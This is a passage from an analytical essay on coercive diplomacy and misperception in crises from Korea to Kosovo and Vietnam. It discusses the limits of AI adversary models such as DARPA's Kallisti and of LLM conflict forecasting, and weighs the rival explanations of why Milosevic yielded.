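That order might have come from a government hiding weapons or from one removing the last grounds for suspicion. As with the German ships, analysts took ambiguous evidence as support for the explanation they already believed. Saddam had made their error easier. The CIA's postwar survey of Iraq's weapons, led by Charles Duelfer, found that he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. He could not easily convince the United States that he had disarmed while keeping Iran unsure.

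Saddam also misjudged the Americans again. Woods and colleagues found that he expected France and Russia to restrain Washington, thought any attack would probably stop at bombing, and worried more about a revolt at home. On 17 March 2003, George W. Bush gave him 48 hours to leave the country. American troops invaded three days later and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Even if Saddam had read the threat correctly, his government might not have survived, because the final demand was that he give up power.

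### Is this only hindsight?

Zhou's warning is easy to pick out now that we know China intervened, but officials at the time had to weigh it against evidence that pointed the other way. On 22 September, in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State* (1950), Wilkinson passed on a report he thought reliable that Zhou had said China would stay out unless attacked. Ovodenko notes that two days earlier Panikkar had seemed to support the CIA's view that China was taking no direct part in the fighting, but had also warned that crossing the parallel might bring in China or the Soviet Union. An official could have cited Panikkar's message as evidence that China would intervene or that it would stay out.

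Jervis made a similar point about the 1930s. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but Churchill was no more open-minded about the evidence. Both men fitted each German move into what they already believed. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, adds that misperceptions are difficult to identify and even harder to establish as causes of war. For example, to blame the Korean disaster on misreading Zhou, a historian has to show that Truman would have stopped at the 38th parallel if he had believed Zhou's warning.

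These four crises are also famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they can't show how often governments misread signals. Historians write fewer books about successes, such as China's warnings to the United States in 1965. China said, through British diplomats among others, that it would fight if the Americans carried the Vietnam War to China. Washington took the warnings seriously and never invaded North Vietnam, partly because officials remembered Korea.

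Memories of an earlier crisis can also mislead. In February 1951 British officials were inclined to dismiss another of Zhou's warnings as propaganda, but they worried that he might mean it this time too, and that China might enter the war in Indochina (Penfield, 1951). China never sent its army openly into the French war there. Taking every later threat seriously because Zhou had meant his warning in 1950 would have been as mechanical as dismissing them all.

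The hindsight objection therefore weakens the charge that officials were foolish, but some of their errors were visible at the time. In October 1950 Clubb and Johnson had much the same information as Acheson and were more cautious with it. The CIA's historians, writing in 1955, admitted they had the benefit of hindsight but could still point to dozens of reports that the agency had explained away one by one. Jervis observed that people dismiss contradictory evidence more easily when it arrives in small pieces.

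He recommended that governments write down in advance what evidence would count against their view, and assign someone to argue for the unpopular one. The same practices would suit a planner that proposes signals and any machine that predicts how an adversary will respond. Before the 1969 alert, Nixon's staff could have listed what Moscow would do if it understood the message, if it understood but thought Nixon was bluffing, and if it had no idea what the bombers were for. Moscow's most likely response in all three cases might have been to do nothing. The alert would then have risked an accident with nuclear weapons while teaching the staff almost nothing about Soviet leaders.

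## Building a machine model of the adversary

An adversary model is a representation of what the other side believes, wants and is likely to do. Nixon's staff needed one to predict how Moscow would react to a secret nuclear alert. Anyone who plans coercion has one, even if only in their head. An AI planner needs one too, whether programmers write it as equations or a language model learns it from text.

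The model has to include the target's beliefs, which set *p* and *q*, and its values, which set *D* and *H*. It also has to represent how the target decides, because members of a cabinet may disagree about all four numbers, as China's leaders did before they entered the Korean War. Finally, it has to include how the target interpreted earlier signals, because a government that took the last bombing pause as a sign of weakness will probably interpret the next one the same way.

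### Kallisti and its predecessors

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, wants to build a machine model of the adversary. In December 2024 it published a notice, *Theory of Mind*, about helping officials "optimize strategies for deterring or incentivizing actions by adversaries". Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to work out what others think and want. According to The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord*, DARPA then renamed the program Kallisti, a word associated with the mythical apple that led to the Trojan War.

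In *Kallisti* (2025), a solicitation dated 6 February 2025, DARPA asks for software that models an adversary's strategies, its "risk and reward structures", and its beliefs about its surroundings. People and algorithms would then explore possible courses of action in simulation, "enabling deterrence and compellence". DARPA omitted that phrase from a version dated 26 February.

DARPA's *Kallisti Proposers Day Announcement* (2025) doesn't make clear whose mind the software would model. It refers to "adversarial platform situational awareness", and in military usage a platform is usually a ship, aircraft or vehicle. Working out what a warship's crew can see is much easier than working out what a cabinet wants. DARPA also asks for a way to break a strategy into "basis vectors", simple components that combine in different proportions. For example, a government's behaviour might be mostly caution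 with some opportunism, and the software would track changes in the mixture.

Kallisti is due to last 30 months, in sprints of 12, 6 and 12 months, and teams must meet each sprint's goals to enter the next. Keller (2025) reported in *Wanted* that DARPA expected to award several contracts and wanted proposals by 4 April 2025. No contractor or result appears to be public. If work began that autumn, the first sprint ended in autumn 2026 and the program will run until spring 2028. Some details are in an addendum with restricted circulation, possibly including how DARPA will judge the models.

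*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, a battle-planning program from an earlier DARPA project. Nine officers graded its plans and plans by Army staffs without knowing which were which. CADET averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the staffs 4.4, a difference small enough to be chance. CADET did not look ahead at all, though its plans seemed to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead. It applied stock rules, such as one that enemy artillery in range will fire on a unit passing through friendly lines. It had no representation of what the enemy believed or wanted, and the officers could not tell that from the plans.

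DARPA started RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) in 2004 to predict the next moves of irregular fighters in cities and detect their deceptions. COMPASS followed in 2018, for conflicts between peace and open war. DARPA's *Making Gray-Zone Activity more Black and White* (2018) describes software that would pick the stimuli whose effects reveal the most about an adversary's intentions. This automates the try-and-see approach and has the same drawback, since the adversary also learns from each probe.

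### Working backwards from choices

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what someone did and works out the goal. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out the approach in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the basic rule, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(goal given action) ∝ P(action given goal) × P(goal)

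This is Bayes' rule again. To estimate how likely the action would be under each goal, the software imagines planning for that goal, and treats an action as more likely the better it serves the goal. Newer versions infer goals and beliefs together. They also allow for mistakes, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does with a number, *β*, for how reliably someone picks the cheapest option. For a government facing a threat, this becomes

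P(refuse) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × (cost of complying − cost of refusing)))

The government chooses either option with equal probability when *β* is zero, and almost always chooses the one with the smaller loss when *β* is very large.

Suppose for now that the target fully trusts the coercer's assurance, so *q* is zero. A target that makes no mistakes then refuses if *D* > *pH*. Let *H* be 100. A target with *D* at 90 and *p* at 0.8 refuses, because it would lose 90 by giving way and expect to lose only 80 by refusing. A target with *D* at 30 and *p* at 0.2 also refuses, because 30 is more than 20.

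These two targets need different treatment. The target with *D* at 90 already believes the threat, and the coercer would have to raise *p* above 0.9 to change its answer, so asking for less would be easier. The target with *D* at 30 doesn't care much about the issue but thinks the coercer is bluffing. If the coercer can raise *p* above 0.3, it can get everything it asked for.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't help to tell them apart. Refusing is cheaper by 10 for both, so they refuse equally often whatever *β* is (73 per cent of the time if *β* is 0.1). A planner that began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would still think so after any number of refusals of the same offer. Bringing *q* back adds another explanation:

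| Why the target refuses | *D* | *p* | *q* | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cares a great deal | 90 | 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 90 | A smaller demand |
| It doubts the threat | 30 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 30 | A more believable threat |
| It doubts the assurance | 30 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 80 | 90 | A more believable assurance |

The coercer can narrow this down by cutting the demand by a sixth. *D* then falls from 90 to 75 for the target that cares a great deal, which complies, and from 30 to 25 for the others, which still refuse. But the target may take the smaller demand as a sign of weakness. If that lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.7, the target that cares a great deal expects to lose only 70 by refusing, so it refuses too, and the planner wrongly concludes that the size of the demand wasn't the problem.

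### Preferences and rationality

All three targets in the table weigh their potential losses sensibly. Real governments make systematic mistakes, which makes it harder to infer what they want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into what it wants and the procedure, including its biases, that turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some procedure would produce that behaviour from those wants. So behaviour alone can't reveal both the wants and the procedure, even to an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

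A government that rejects every ultimatum may value its independence and choose well, or it may want nothing in particular and refuse by reflex. It may even want to surrender but always do the opposite of what it wants. Nobody would believe that last explanation, but no number of refusals could rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the agent. Reversing both the government's wants and its decision procedure adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that it longs to surrender is about as simple as the explanation that it prizes its independence. The reflex explanation is among the simplest. They also argued, without a proof, that a realistic account of human biases would be longer than these absurd ones because it contains so much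 detail.

People still understand each other, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". A model of a government might assume that leaders want to survive and stay in power, and that they usually choose the option that looks less harmful to them. These assumptions rule out the absurd explanations but leave all three rows of the table. Assuming that leaders speak more frankly to their advisers than to foreign ambassadors would help distinguish the three, because intercepted conversations could then show whether a government doubts the threat or the assurance. Historians used Saddam's recordings in much the same way.

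Each assumption can be false for a particular leader. If a government always overrates its own army, it will keep refusing demands that it should accept. A model that treats mistakes as random will then assign a high probability to the government valuing the territory very highly, and further refusals will raise that probability.

### Scarce, dated and planted evidence

A planner may have only two or three past crises that involve the leader it faces. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) shows how a model can fail when it has little information about a place. The paper tested whether two older language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, could predict if conflicts would escalate, using only what they had learned in training. For seven thinly covered countries, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but only 53 escalated. Llama still scored better than GPT-4o, 0.40 to 0.32, on a common measure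 that combines missed escalations with false alarms, so a staff that looked only at the scores would have picked Llama even though it gave the same answer every time.

Leaders also change their aims or are replaced. A model built on decades of Ali Khamenei's decisions lost much of its value when he died in the attack of February 2026. His son Mojtaba took over within days, with almost no public record of handling a crisis. Kallisti's search for changes in strategy is meant for problems like this. But a model that gives less weight to old decisions to detect changes sooner has even fewer decisions to learn from. It also can't include decisions that a government has hidden, as China hid its entry into Korea.

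Some of the evidence may be meant to mislead the model. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* is about choosing animated characters' movements so that viewers infer a particular goal. A government can choose its actions to influence a planner's inferences in the same way. In the table, the target that doubts the threat wants to pass for the one that cares a great deal, since it would then face a smaller demand. It could hold rallies about the disputed province or write the province into its constitution.

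Kott and Ownby warned of this danger in RAID, whose pattern recognition an enemy might use to deceive the program's owners. One defence they describe is to be more suspicious of whichever explanation would benefit the enemy most if the planner believed it. This would catch some bluffs, but it would also make sincere warnings look suspicious, because a government that really cares a great deal also benefits from being believed.

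### The case for a machine model

Human analysts have all these problems too, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them as much as to software. Analysts also tend to fit news into what they already believe, as Jervis found, and a machine might do better. It can consider thousands of combinations of beliefs, values and factions in the time a staff takes to discuss three, and it can keep every explanation in the table under consideration. If it gives the three explanations probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it can show a commander that a smaller demand has about an even chance of working, and which new evidence would change that advice. Analysts can do this on paper, but it is tedious, and a briefing is easier to follow if it gives only one explanation.

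People may also start by assuming that an opponent reasons much as they do. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) builds that habit into a theoretical model of when reasoning about other minds is worthwhile. Software could try several assumptions about how far ahead the opponent thinks. Gurney warns that reasoning about other minds can be wasted or even harmful in simple situations. In ASIST, another DARPA program, AI coaches with some ability to model minds helped search-and-rescue teams, but the ability made little difference because people could do well at the tasks without much social interaction. Crises between governments are a better use for this ability, because each side knows important things the other doesn't.

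Probabilities from a language model need careful interpretation, however. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again. If a simulated government gives way in 60 of 100 runs, the 60 per cent may reflect the model's instability more than uncertainty about what the real government would do.

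### Tests on real decisions

Past crises make poor tests for language models. A model asked what China will do in October 1950 was trained on text saying that China intervened, and telling it to ignore this doesn't reliably work. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, therefore used the war with Iran as it unfolded. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave several models the news up to each one, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check. The models, which newer ones have since replaced, were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals.

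On 27 February, the day before the attack, the models generally described Washington as having gone beyond routine pressure. But when the researchers asked separately whether Washington might still prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash described the military build-up mainly as leverage, although Gemini had just called it genuine preparation for war. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently described the build-up as having created its own momentum. Claude was right, but one decision is very little evidence that it models Washington better than the others do.

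These forecasts give some support to the hope that machines are less likely to stick to one story. Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 had lasted only 12 days, but several models predicted that this one would go further, citing changed conditions. But Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that models usually revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently. Later news may also have leaked into their own test, since news sites often update their stories. One answer listed under 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment, which their timeline puts on 3 March.

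Other tests are further from a leader's decisions in a crisis. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models predict how individual members would vote, and found that the predictions leaned to the centre-left. The researchers could detect this because parliaments publish their votes, but a similar slant in a model of a secretive cabinet might go unnoticed for years. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human players in four crisis simulations. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes nuclear games in which models forecast their opponent's move every turn. Neither study shows how well a model can predict a head of government.

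A model that forecasts a target's behavior well may not be able to identify what would coerce it. All three targets in the table refuse the original offer equally often, so a model that confused them could still forecast their refusals perfectly. A more useful test would be whether the model can predict what a target would do if the demand were smaller, the threat more believable or the assurance firmer. But a government can make only one of those offers at a time, so it never learns how the target would have answered the others.

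## Who or what made Milosevic yield in 1999

On 3 June 1999 Slobodan Milosevic, the president of Yugoslavia, agreed to pull his forces out of Kosovo. By then NATO had stepped up its bombing of Yugoslavia, and there was talk of an invasion. Russia had also stopped backing him, and NATO had softened some of its terms. An AI planner that learns from past crises would need to know which of these made him yield, but scholars still disagree.

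### From Rambouillet to the settlement

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a large Albanian majority. Milosevic had risen to power by championing its Serb minority, and he abolished the province's autonomy in 1989. In 1998 his forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians into the hills while fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a guerrilla movement that wanted independence. That October, under threat of NATO bombing, he agreed to reduce his forces and admit 2,000 unarmed observers. The violence continued, and in January 1999 Serbs massacred 45 Albanians. The United States, Russia and the main European governments then summoned both sides to talks at Rambouillet in France.

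The Rambouillet draft would have put a NATO-led force in Kosovo and removed nearly all Serb troops. After three years, an international meeting would have settled the province's future, partly on the basis of "the will of the people". American officials showed the Albanian delegates a draft letter confirming that this meant a right to hold a referendum. The Albanians signed on 18 March, but Milosevic refused, and NATO began bombing on 24 March.

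Both sides seem to have expected a short campaign. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that talk of two or three days of bombing was common in NATO circles and reached Belgrade. Milosevic had given way over Bosnia in 1995 and again in October 1998, and *The Kosovo War, 25 Years Later* (Crooked Timber, 2024) recalls that many people thought the Serbs would quickly give in. Milosevic had a precedent from December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days and stopped, although Saddam Hussein had conceded nothing.

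Serb forces then expelled about 863,000 Albanians from Kosovo. Milosevic apparently hoped the refugees would divide the alliance, but their treatment made it more determined. On 27 May he still insisted on a United Nations force without troops from the countries bombing Yugoslavia, and wanted to keep 15,000 soldiers and 10,000 police in the province. On 2 June the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, brought NATO's terms to Belgrade, with the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, beside him. Ahtisaari said the terms were not negotiable and the next offer would be worse. Milosevic accepted the following day. The bombing ended on 10 June, after 78 days.

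| | Rambouillet draft | June settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Serb forces | Down to 2,500 border troops and 75 police within a year | All out within 11 days, with hundreds allowed back later |
| Foreign troops | A NATO-led force under NATO's political control | A UN-authorised force with "substantial" NATO participation |
| Where NATO could go | All of Yugoslavia | Kosovo only |
| Civilian oversight | A European security organisation, the OSCE | The United Nations |
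| Kosovo's future | Review after three years, partly by "the will of the people" | Self-government that respects Yugoslav sovereignty, with no mention of a vote |

The settlement was harsher than Rambouillet on troops and gentler on sovereignty.

### The rival explanations

By June NATO had hit Serbia's bridges, power grid and factories, including some owned by Milosevic's associates. Hosmer concludes that this damage put far more pressure on Belgrade than attacks on the army, which survived largely intact. Conrad Crane, in The National Interest, also credits the destruction of civilian infrastructure. If they are right, Kosovo is an exception to Pape's finding that hurting civilians rarely wins territory.

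Hosmer also argues that the bombing made it safer for Milosevic to concede. In his view, Milosevic judged every option by its effect on his hold on power. In March, 91 per cent of Serbs in one survey opposed NATO troops in Kosovo, so he could have lost office by letting them in. After two months of air raids, people mainly wanted the bombing to stop, and nobody demonstrated against the settlement. On this account, bombing raised the threatened harm, *H*, and lowered *D*, what he stood to lose by giving way. But both effects built up over weeks, so they don't explain why he yielded on 3 June rather than in mid-May or July.

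Fear of heavier bombing fits the timing better, and it is the reason Serb leaders gave. NATO's strike sorties rose from about 150 a day at the start of May to more than 300 on each of the last three days before Ahtisaari's visit. Milosevic asked both envoys whether accepting would stop the bombing, and both said yes. In a television interview in December 2000, he said that rejecting a plan backed by Russia would have led to "even more massive bombing". Stigler argues in *A Clear Victory for Air Power* that the threat of continued and intensified bombing was the only military condition needed for Milosevic's decision.

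NATO was much less free to escalate than Serb leaders seem to have believed. Its commanders thought their rules were too strict, and several allied governments had proposed pauses in the bombing. Serb leaders also had reasons to exaggerate the threat. General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who commanded the Yugoslav army in Kosovo, said NATO had threatened to raze every city in Serbia, but he was speaking to discontented reservists after a humiliating withdrawal. Hosmer allows for some exaggeration but still thinks the fear was real. The US Air Force sponsored his study, so its conclusion about air power deserves careful checking, though he also reports that the air force largely failed to destroy the Serb army.

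Daalder and O'Hanlon (2000), in *Winning Ugly*, give more weight to the prospect of a ground invasion. When the bombing began, President Clinton said he did not intend to send troops to fight in Kosovo. On 18 May he said that no option should be off the table. NATO also announced a larger peacekeeping force for the region, and its troops in Albania were repairing roads that an invading army would need.

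An invasion was still months away, however. NATO commanders thought it would take at least 150,000 troops, and the general in charge of the force in Macedonia said his troops could not fight their way in. Stigler argues that the signs of a coming invasion look convincing only in hindsight. Hosmer found just one Serb source who called the threat of invasion a primary reason for yielding, an unnamed official interviewed by American congressional auditors. The silence of other Serb officials is not strong evidence against that explanation, though. General Pavkovic, for example, claimed his army would have beaten NATO on the ground, so he could hardly admit that his government gave in because it feared an invasion.

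Russia's change of position was the most abrupt pressure on Milosevic. Russia was the only major power that had been friendly to him, and in late May he could still hope that it would get him better terms. Six days later its envoy endorsed NATO's terms. The Yugoslav foreign minister called the loss of Russian support "very relevant", but said that stopping the attacks mattered more. Blaming a Russian betrayal was also convenient, because it was less embarrassing than admitting defeat.

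Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* gives almost the opposite account, in which he yielded because he and Moscow had a plan for Russian troops to occupy north-eastern Kosovo and keep it for Serbia. Some troops reached Pristina, the provincial capital, but Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria closed their airspace to reinforcements and left them stranded. This shows what Moscow tried to do after the settlement, but it is much weaker evidence that Milosevic was counting on the plan when he accepted.

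The KLA's ground offensive is the least supported explanation for why Milosevic yielded. The KLA attacked from Albania in late May, and its admirers said the offensive forced Serb units to gather where aircraft could hit them. But it advanced only a few miles in two weeks, and inspectors later found little damaged equipment on the battlefield around Mount Pastrik. In mid-May, the KLA had between 3,000 and 5,000 fighters inside Kosovo, against at least 55,000 Serb soldiers and police.

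Finally, Milosevic may have yielded because the offer had improved. Posen's *The War for Kosovo* explains Milosevic's decisions to fight and to settle as parts of a strategy, and on that view the fighting won him softer terms. On 10 June he told Yugoslavs, "We have not given up Kosovo", and pointed to the UN's role and its guarantee of their country's territory. But he needed to present a defeat as a success, so he would have said something similar whatever his reason for yielding. Western officials told Hosmer that they would have dropped NATO's right to move through the rest of Yugoslavia if the Serbs had asked at Rambouillet. If so, Milosevic could have had that concession without a war.

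The evidence best supports a combination of causes. Bombing made Milosevic want a settlement, Russia's endorsement convinced him that he would not get a better one, and the new wording on sovereignty made the terms easier to justify at home. Byman and Waxman propose a somewhat different combination: fear for the regime's stability, the threat of invasion, and Serbia's inability to hurt NATO, which they attribute above all to its failure to secure Moscow's support. They think air power contributed to all three.

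### One decision, several causes

When a journalist asked NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, why the Serbs had withdrawn, he answered, "You'll have to ask Milosevic, and he'll never tell you." Hosmer worked without cabinet records or long interviews with Milosevic, and called conclusions about Milosevic's motives "somewhat speculative". No later archival study appears to have settled the question.

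Even a truthful answer might not have separated the causes. Suppose that in mid-May Milosevic put the chance of the threatened harm at 0.6 if he refused (*p*) and 0.1 if he complied (*q*), with *H* at 100 and *D* at 70. The left side of the inequality, (*p* − *q*)*H*, is then 50, so he refuses. Now suppose that heavier bombing raises *H* to 130, Russia's shift raises *p* to 0.75, and softer terms lower *D* to 60. These figures are invented, but they show how causes can combine:

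| What changes | (*p* − *q*)*H* | *D* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing only | 65 | 70 | Refuses |
| Russia only | 65 | 70 | Refuses |
| Terms only | 50 | 60 | Refuses |
| Bombing and Russia | 84.5 | 70 | Yields |
| Bombing and terms | 65 | 60 | Yields |
| Russia and terms | 65 | 60 | Yields |
| All three | 84.5 | 60 | Yields |

A common test of a cause is whether the result would have happened without it. Milosevic would have yielded even if any one of the three changes had been missing, so none of them passes. If only the bombing and the terms had changed, he would have refused had either been missing, so both would pass and each could be credited with the whole result. The credit that bombing deserves therefore depends on what else was happening.

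The causes also affected one another. Yeltsin seems to have stopped backing Milosevic partly because he thought NATO was about to invade. If so, the invasion threat could have done much to make Milosevic yield, even if he never took it seriously.

When two explanations compete, the surrender alone does little to decide between them. Suppose a historian initially thinks fear of bombing and fear of invasion are equally likely to have been decisive. If the surrender had a probability of 0.5 under the bombing explanation and 0.4 under the invasion explanation, Bayes' rule moves the odds from even to 5 to 4 in favour of bombing, which raises the historian's confidence in that explanation from 50 to 56 per cent.

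Milosevic's interview adds little more evidence. He might well have blamed the bombing even if the threat of invasion made him yield, because saving civilians is a more honourable reason to surrender than fearing for his own safety. If he had a 90 per cent chance of blaming the bombing when it was the real reason and a 75 per cent chance when invasion was, the interview moves the odds in favour of the bombing explanation only from 5:4 to 3:2. A private record would be much stronger evidence. If the minutes of a meeting on 2 June discussed bombing at length and never mentioned invasion, and such minutes were six times as likely under the bombing explanation, they would move the odds from 5:4 to 7.5:1.

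Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, thought NATO could have won in three or four weeks if it had cut Belgrade's power and destroyed its bridges on the first night. His claim can't be tested, but Hosmer doubts it. Russia needed time to change its position, and Milosevic needed time to discover that refugees and civilian deaths would not split the alliance. With Belgrade already in ruins, he would also have had less left to lose. In 1991 American and allied aircraft cut Baghdad's power on the first night, and that war still lasted about six weeks.

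### Which cases get counted

More cases would help, but coercion cases are not a random sample. NATO bombed Serbia only because Milosevic refused to sign at Rambouillet, and he refused partly because Kosovo mattered unusually much to him. A leader who cared less would probably have signed, leaving no air campaign to study. Coercers also choose whom to threaten, and nobody threatened to bomb Russia over its war in Chechnya later that year.

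Suppose a coercer threatens 100 governments. Sixty care little about the issue and comply at once. The coercer bombs the other 40, and ten of those give in. Threats alone worked in 60 per cent of cases, and bombing worked in 25 per cent of the cases where the coercer used it. A planner that applied the 60 per cent figure to a government that had already refused would greatly overestimate the chance of that government yielding. The 25 per cent figure does not show that bombing is a poor tool in general, because the coercer bombed only the most stubborn targets.

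Selection can even make an advantage look like a disadvantage. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, examined 54 attempts between 1900 and 1980 to deter an attack on another state. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no consistent difference. Fearon, in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), predicted that a defender's threats during a crisis would be more likely to fail if its strong interests were obvious beforehand. He reanalysed Huth and Russett's data and found support for this.

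Suppose 100 states would like to seize a neighbour, 80 of them opportunists and 20 determined. If the neighbour's protector seems not to care much, all 100 prepare to attack. The protector then issues a threat, and 40 of the opportunists back down. The threat has succeeded 40 per cent of the time, and 60 states attack. If the protector obviously cares a great deal, the opportunists never try. Only the 20 determined states prepare to attack, and perhaps five back down when threatened. The success rate falls to 25 per cent, but only 15 states attack. A planner that ranked commitments by how often threats succeeded in a crisis would prefer the first commitment, even though it led to four times as many attacks.

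### What counts as a success

Lebow and Stein had a more basic disagreement with Huth and Russett, over which historical cases counted as successful deterrence. The two sides largely agreed that deterrence succeeds when a state that would otherwise have attacked holds back because of the defender's threat. But a state that masses troops on a border may be planning an attack or trying to frighten its neighbour into paying. If Saddam Hussein had pulled his army back from the Kuwaiti border in July 1990 after a stern American warning, one scholar could have recorded a successful deterrent threat and another a bluff that Saddam had never meant to carry out.

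More data doesn't necessarily resolve a dispute like this. *Practicing Coercion* applied formal tests of necessary and sufficient conditions to cases from both critics and defenders of deterrence theory. The cases Lebow and Stein had used to criticise the theory supported its main hypotheses better than the evidence its defenders had compiled. The article concludes that historical records alone are unlikely to end the argument.

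Scholars of Kosovo also have to choose when the case begins. If it begins with the threat of October 1998, NATO won a concession without bombing, though it didn't last. If it begins at Rambouillet, the threat failed, because Milosevic refused and NATO had to carry it out. If it begins on 24 March, coercion by bombing succeeded. *Pivotal deterrence and the Kosovo war* treats the air war as the result of an earlier failure, since NATO had wanted a political settlement without using force. NATO had also said it was acting to avert a humanitarian catastrophe, but most of the expulsions came after the bombing began. A database that records success in a single column has to omit most of these details.

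Hosmer tries to generalise by comparing Serbia with five other conflicts, from Japan in 1945 to Bosnia in 1995. He says that in all six, leaders faced stalemate or defeat, expected no better terms, could not stop the air attacks, and feared that future damage would be worse than conceding. But all six ended in settlements that the United States accepted. To show that these conditions matter, he would also need to check whether they were missing in cases where leaders held out. The last condition is also hard to judge independently, because the main evidence that leaders feared the damage more than the concession is that they conceded.

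### What a learning planner would take from it

Byman and Waxman reported that by 2000 some military planners were already using their own interpretations of the air war to design future campaigns. An AI planner trained on the same record would need a rule for which of NATO's actions to reinforce. One common method gives the most credit to what happened just before the result and less to anything earlier. Suppose the rule gives full credit to events on 2 June, the day before Milosevic accepted, and reduces the credit by 10 per cent for each earlier day. The heavy strikes of 30 May to 1 June then get between 73 and 90 per cent of full credit, Clinton's remark of 18 May gets about 21 per cent, and the war aims that NATO announced on 6 April get almost nothing. The planner would learn to escalate even if escalation had not moved Milosevic and had only happened last.

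The planner would also give more weight to whatever NATO recorded best. NATO counted its sorties every day, so the planner would have thousands of entries for air strikes. It might have only one for Chernomyrdin's change of position, and none for the private conversations that led to it.

Crediting restraint would be even harder, because logs record few of the strikes that NATO chose not to carry out. Hosmer thinks efforts to limit civilian deaths were crucial to holding the alliance together. On 13 May Germany's Green party, whose support the German government needed to stay in office, voted 444 to 318 for a limited halt to the bombing, rejecting a demand for an unconditional end. A few more bombing errors might have changed that vote. A planner given data only on targets struck and concessions won would count the restrictions on bombing as lost opportunities and recommend removing them.

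People make this mistake too. An essay from the Hoover Institution accuses the American military of "complacent hindsight" about Kosovo, particularly the commanders who blamed politicians for prolonging the war. Colleagues who remember the negotiations can challenge a commander who draws the wrong lesson, but an AI planner's users may not know it has learned the same lesson, because the lesson is stored across thousands of numerical weights.

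Designers could instead have the planner store several explanations of each case, with the odds of each, and compare what they would recommend. If bombing alone made Milosevic yield, the planner would recommend striking harder in a similar crisis. If Russia's shift was essential, it would recommend trying to change the position of the target's main ally before the first strike. Odds of 5 to 4 are too close to justify choosing either course without checking whether the new target has such an ally.

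The planner could learn more by applying one pressure at a time and observing each effect. In 1999 that would have meant holding back some of the pressure while hundreds of thousands of refugees waited in Albania and Macedonia.

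## Measuring an adversary's will

A planner that applied one pressure at a time would learn from each one only if it could tell how far the target's will had weakened. During the 71 days that Milosevic held out under bombing, NATO's only certain evidence about his decision was that he had not yet given in. The US military has looked for earlier signs that an adversary's will is weakening since the 1960s, and its record suggests that Project Grant's promise of "interpretable results" will be hard to keep.

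### Counting in Vietnam

Robert McNamara came to the Pentagon from Ford in 1961 and tried to measure the Vietnam War with the methods that had worked at Ford. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014) describes the body count as the main measure of progress from 1966 to 1968. American strategy was attrition, so analysts looked for a "crossover point" at which the enemy was losing soldiers faster than it could replace them. Some units inflated their counts to please headquarters, and some included civilians.

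Even an honest count would have measured the enemy's numbers and not its will. A HistoryNet review of Gregory Daddis's book on these metrics asks how the Americans could have known whether an enemy that had stopped fighting was unable to go on or was waiting for a better moment.

The Hamlet Evaluation System measured the government's progress in securing the countryside. Each month it turned surveys of 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets into scores on six factors, then combined the scores into one number for senior officials. It generated about 90,000 pages of reports a month, according to History News Network, but the single number left out most of what was specific to each village.

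These metrics have defenders. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the body count was one of many measures and that its limits were known, but adds that nobody could make sense of so much data without a clearer strategy. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon's analysis of the war, mostly blamed poor data rather than the method. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, proposed a similar system for Afghanistan because reports there focused on enemy activity. That is a fair case for surveying villages, but neither system could show whether leaders in Hanoi were losing the will to fight.

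The bombing of North Vietnam was meant to affect its leaders directly. *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study of the Pentagon Papers, lists breaking Hanoi's will among the campaign's five goals. In June 1966 American aircraft began attacking the North's oil depots, and within a month they had reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of its bulk storage. By September, intelligence agencies agreed that the attacks had failed. The North was importing oil in drums, scattering them around the country, and sending as many men and supplies south as before.

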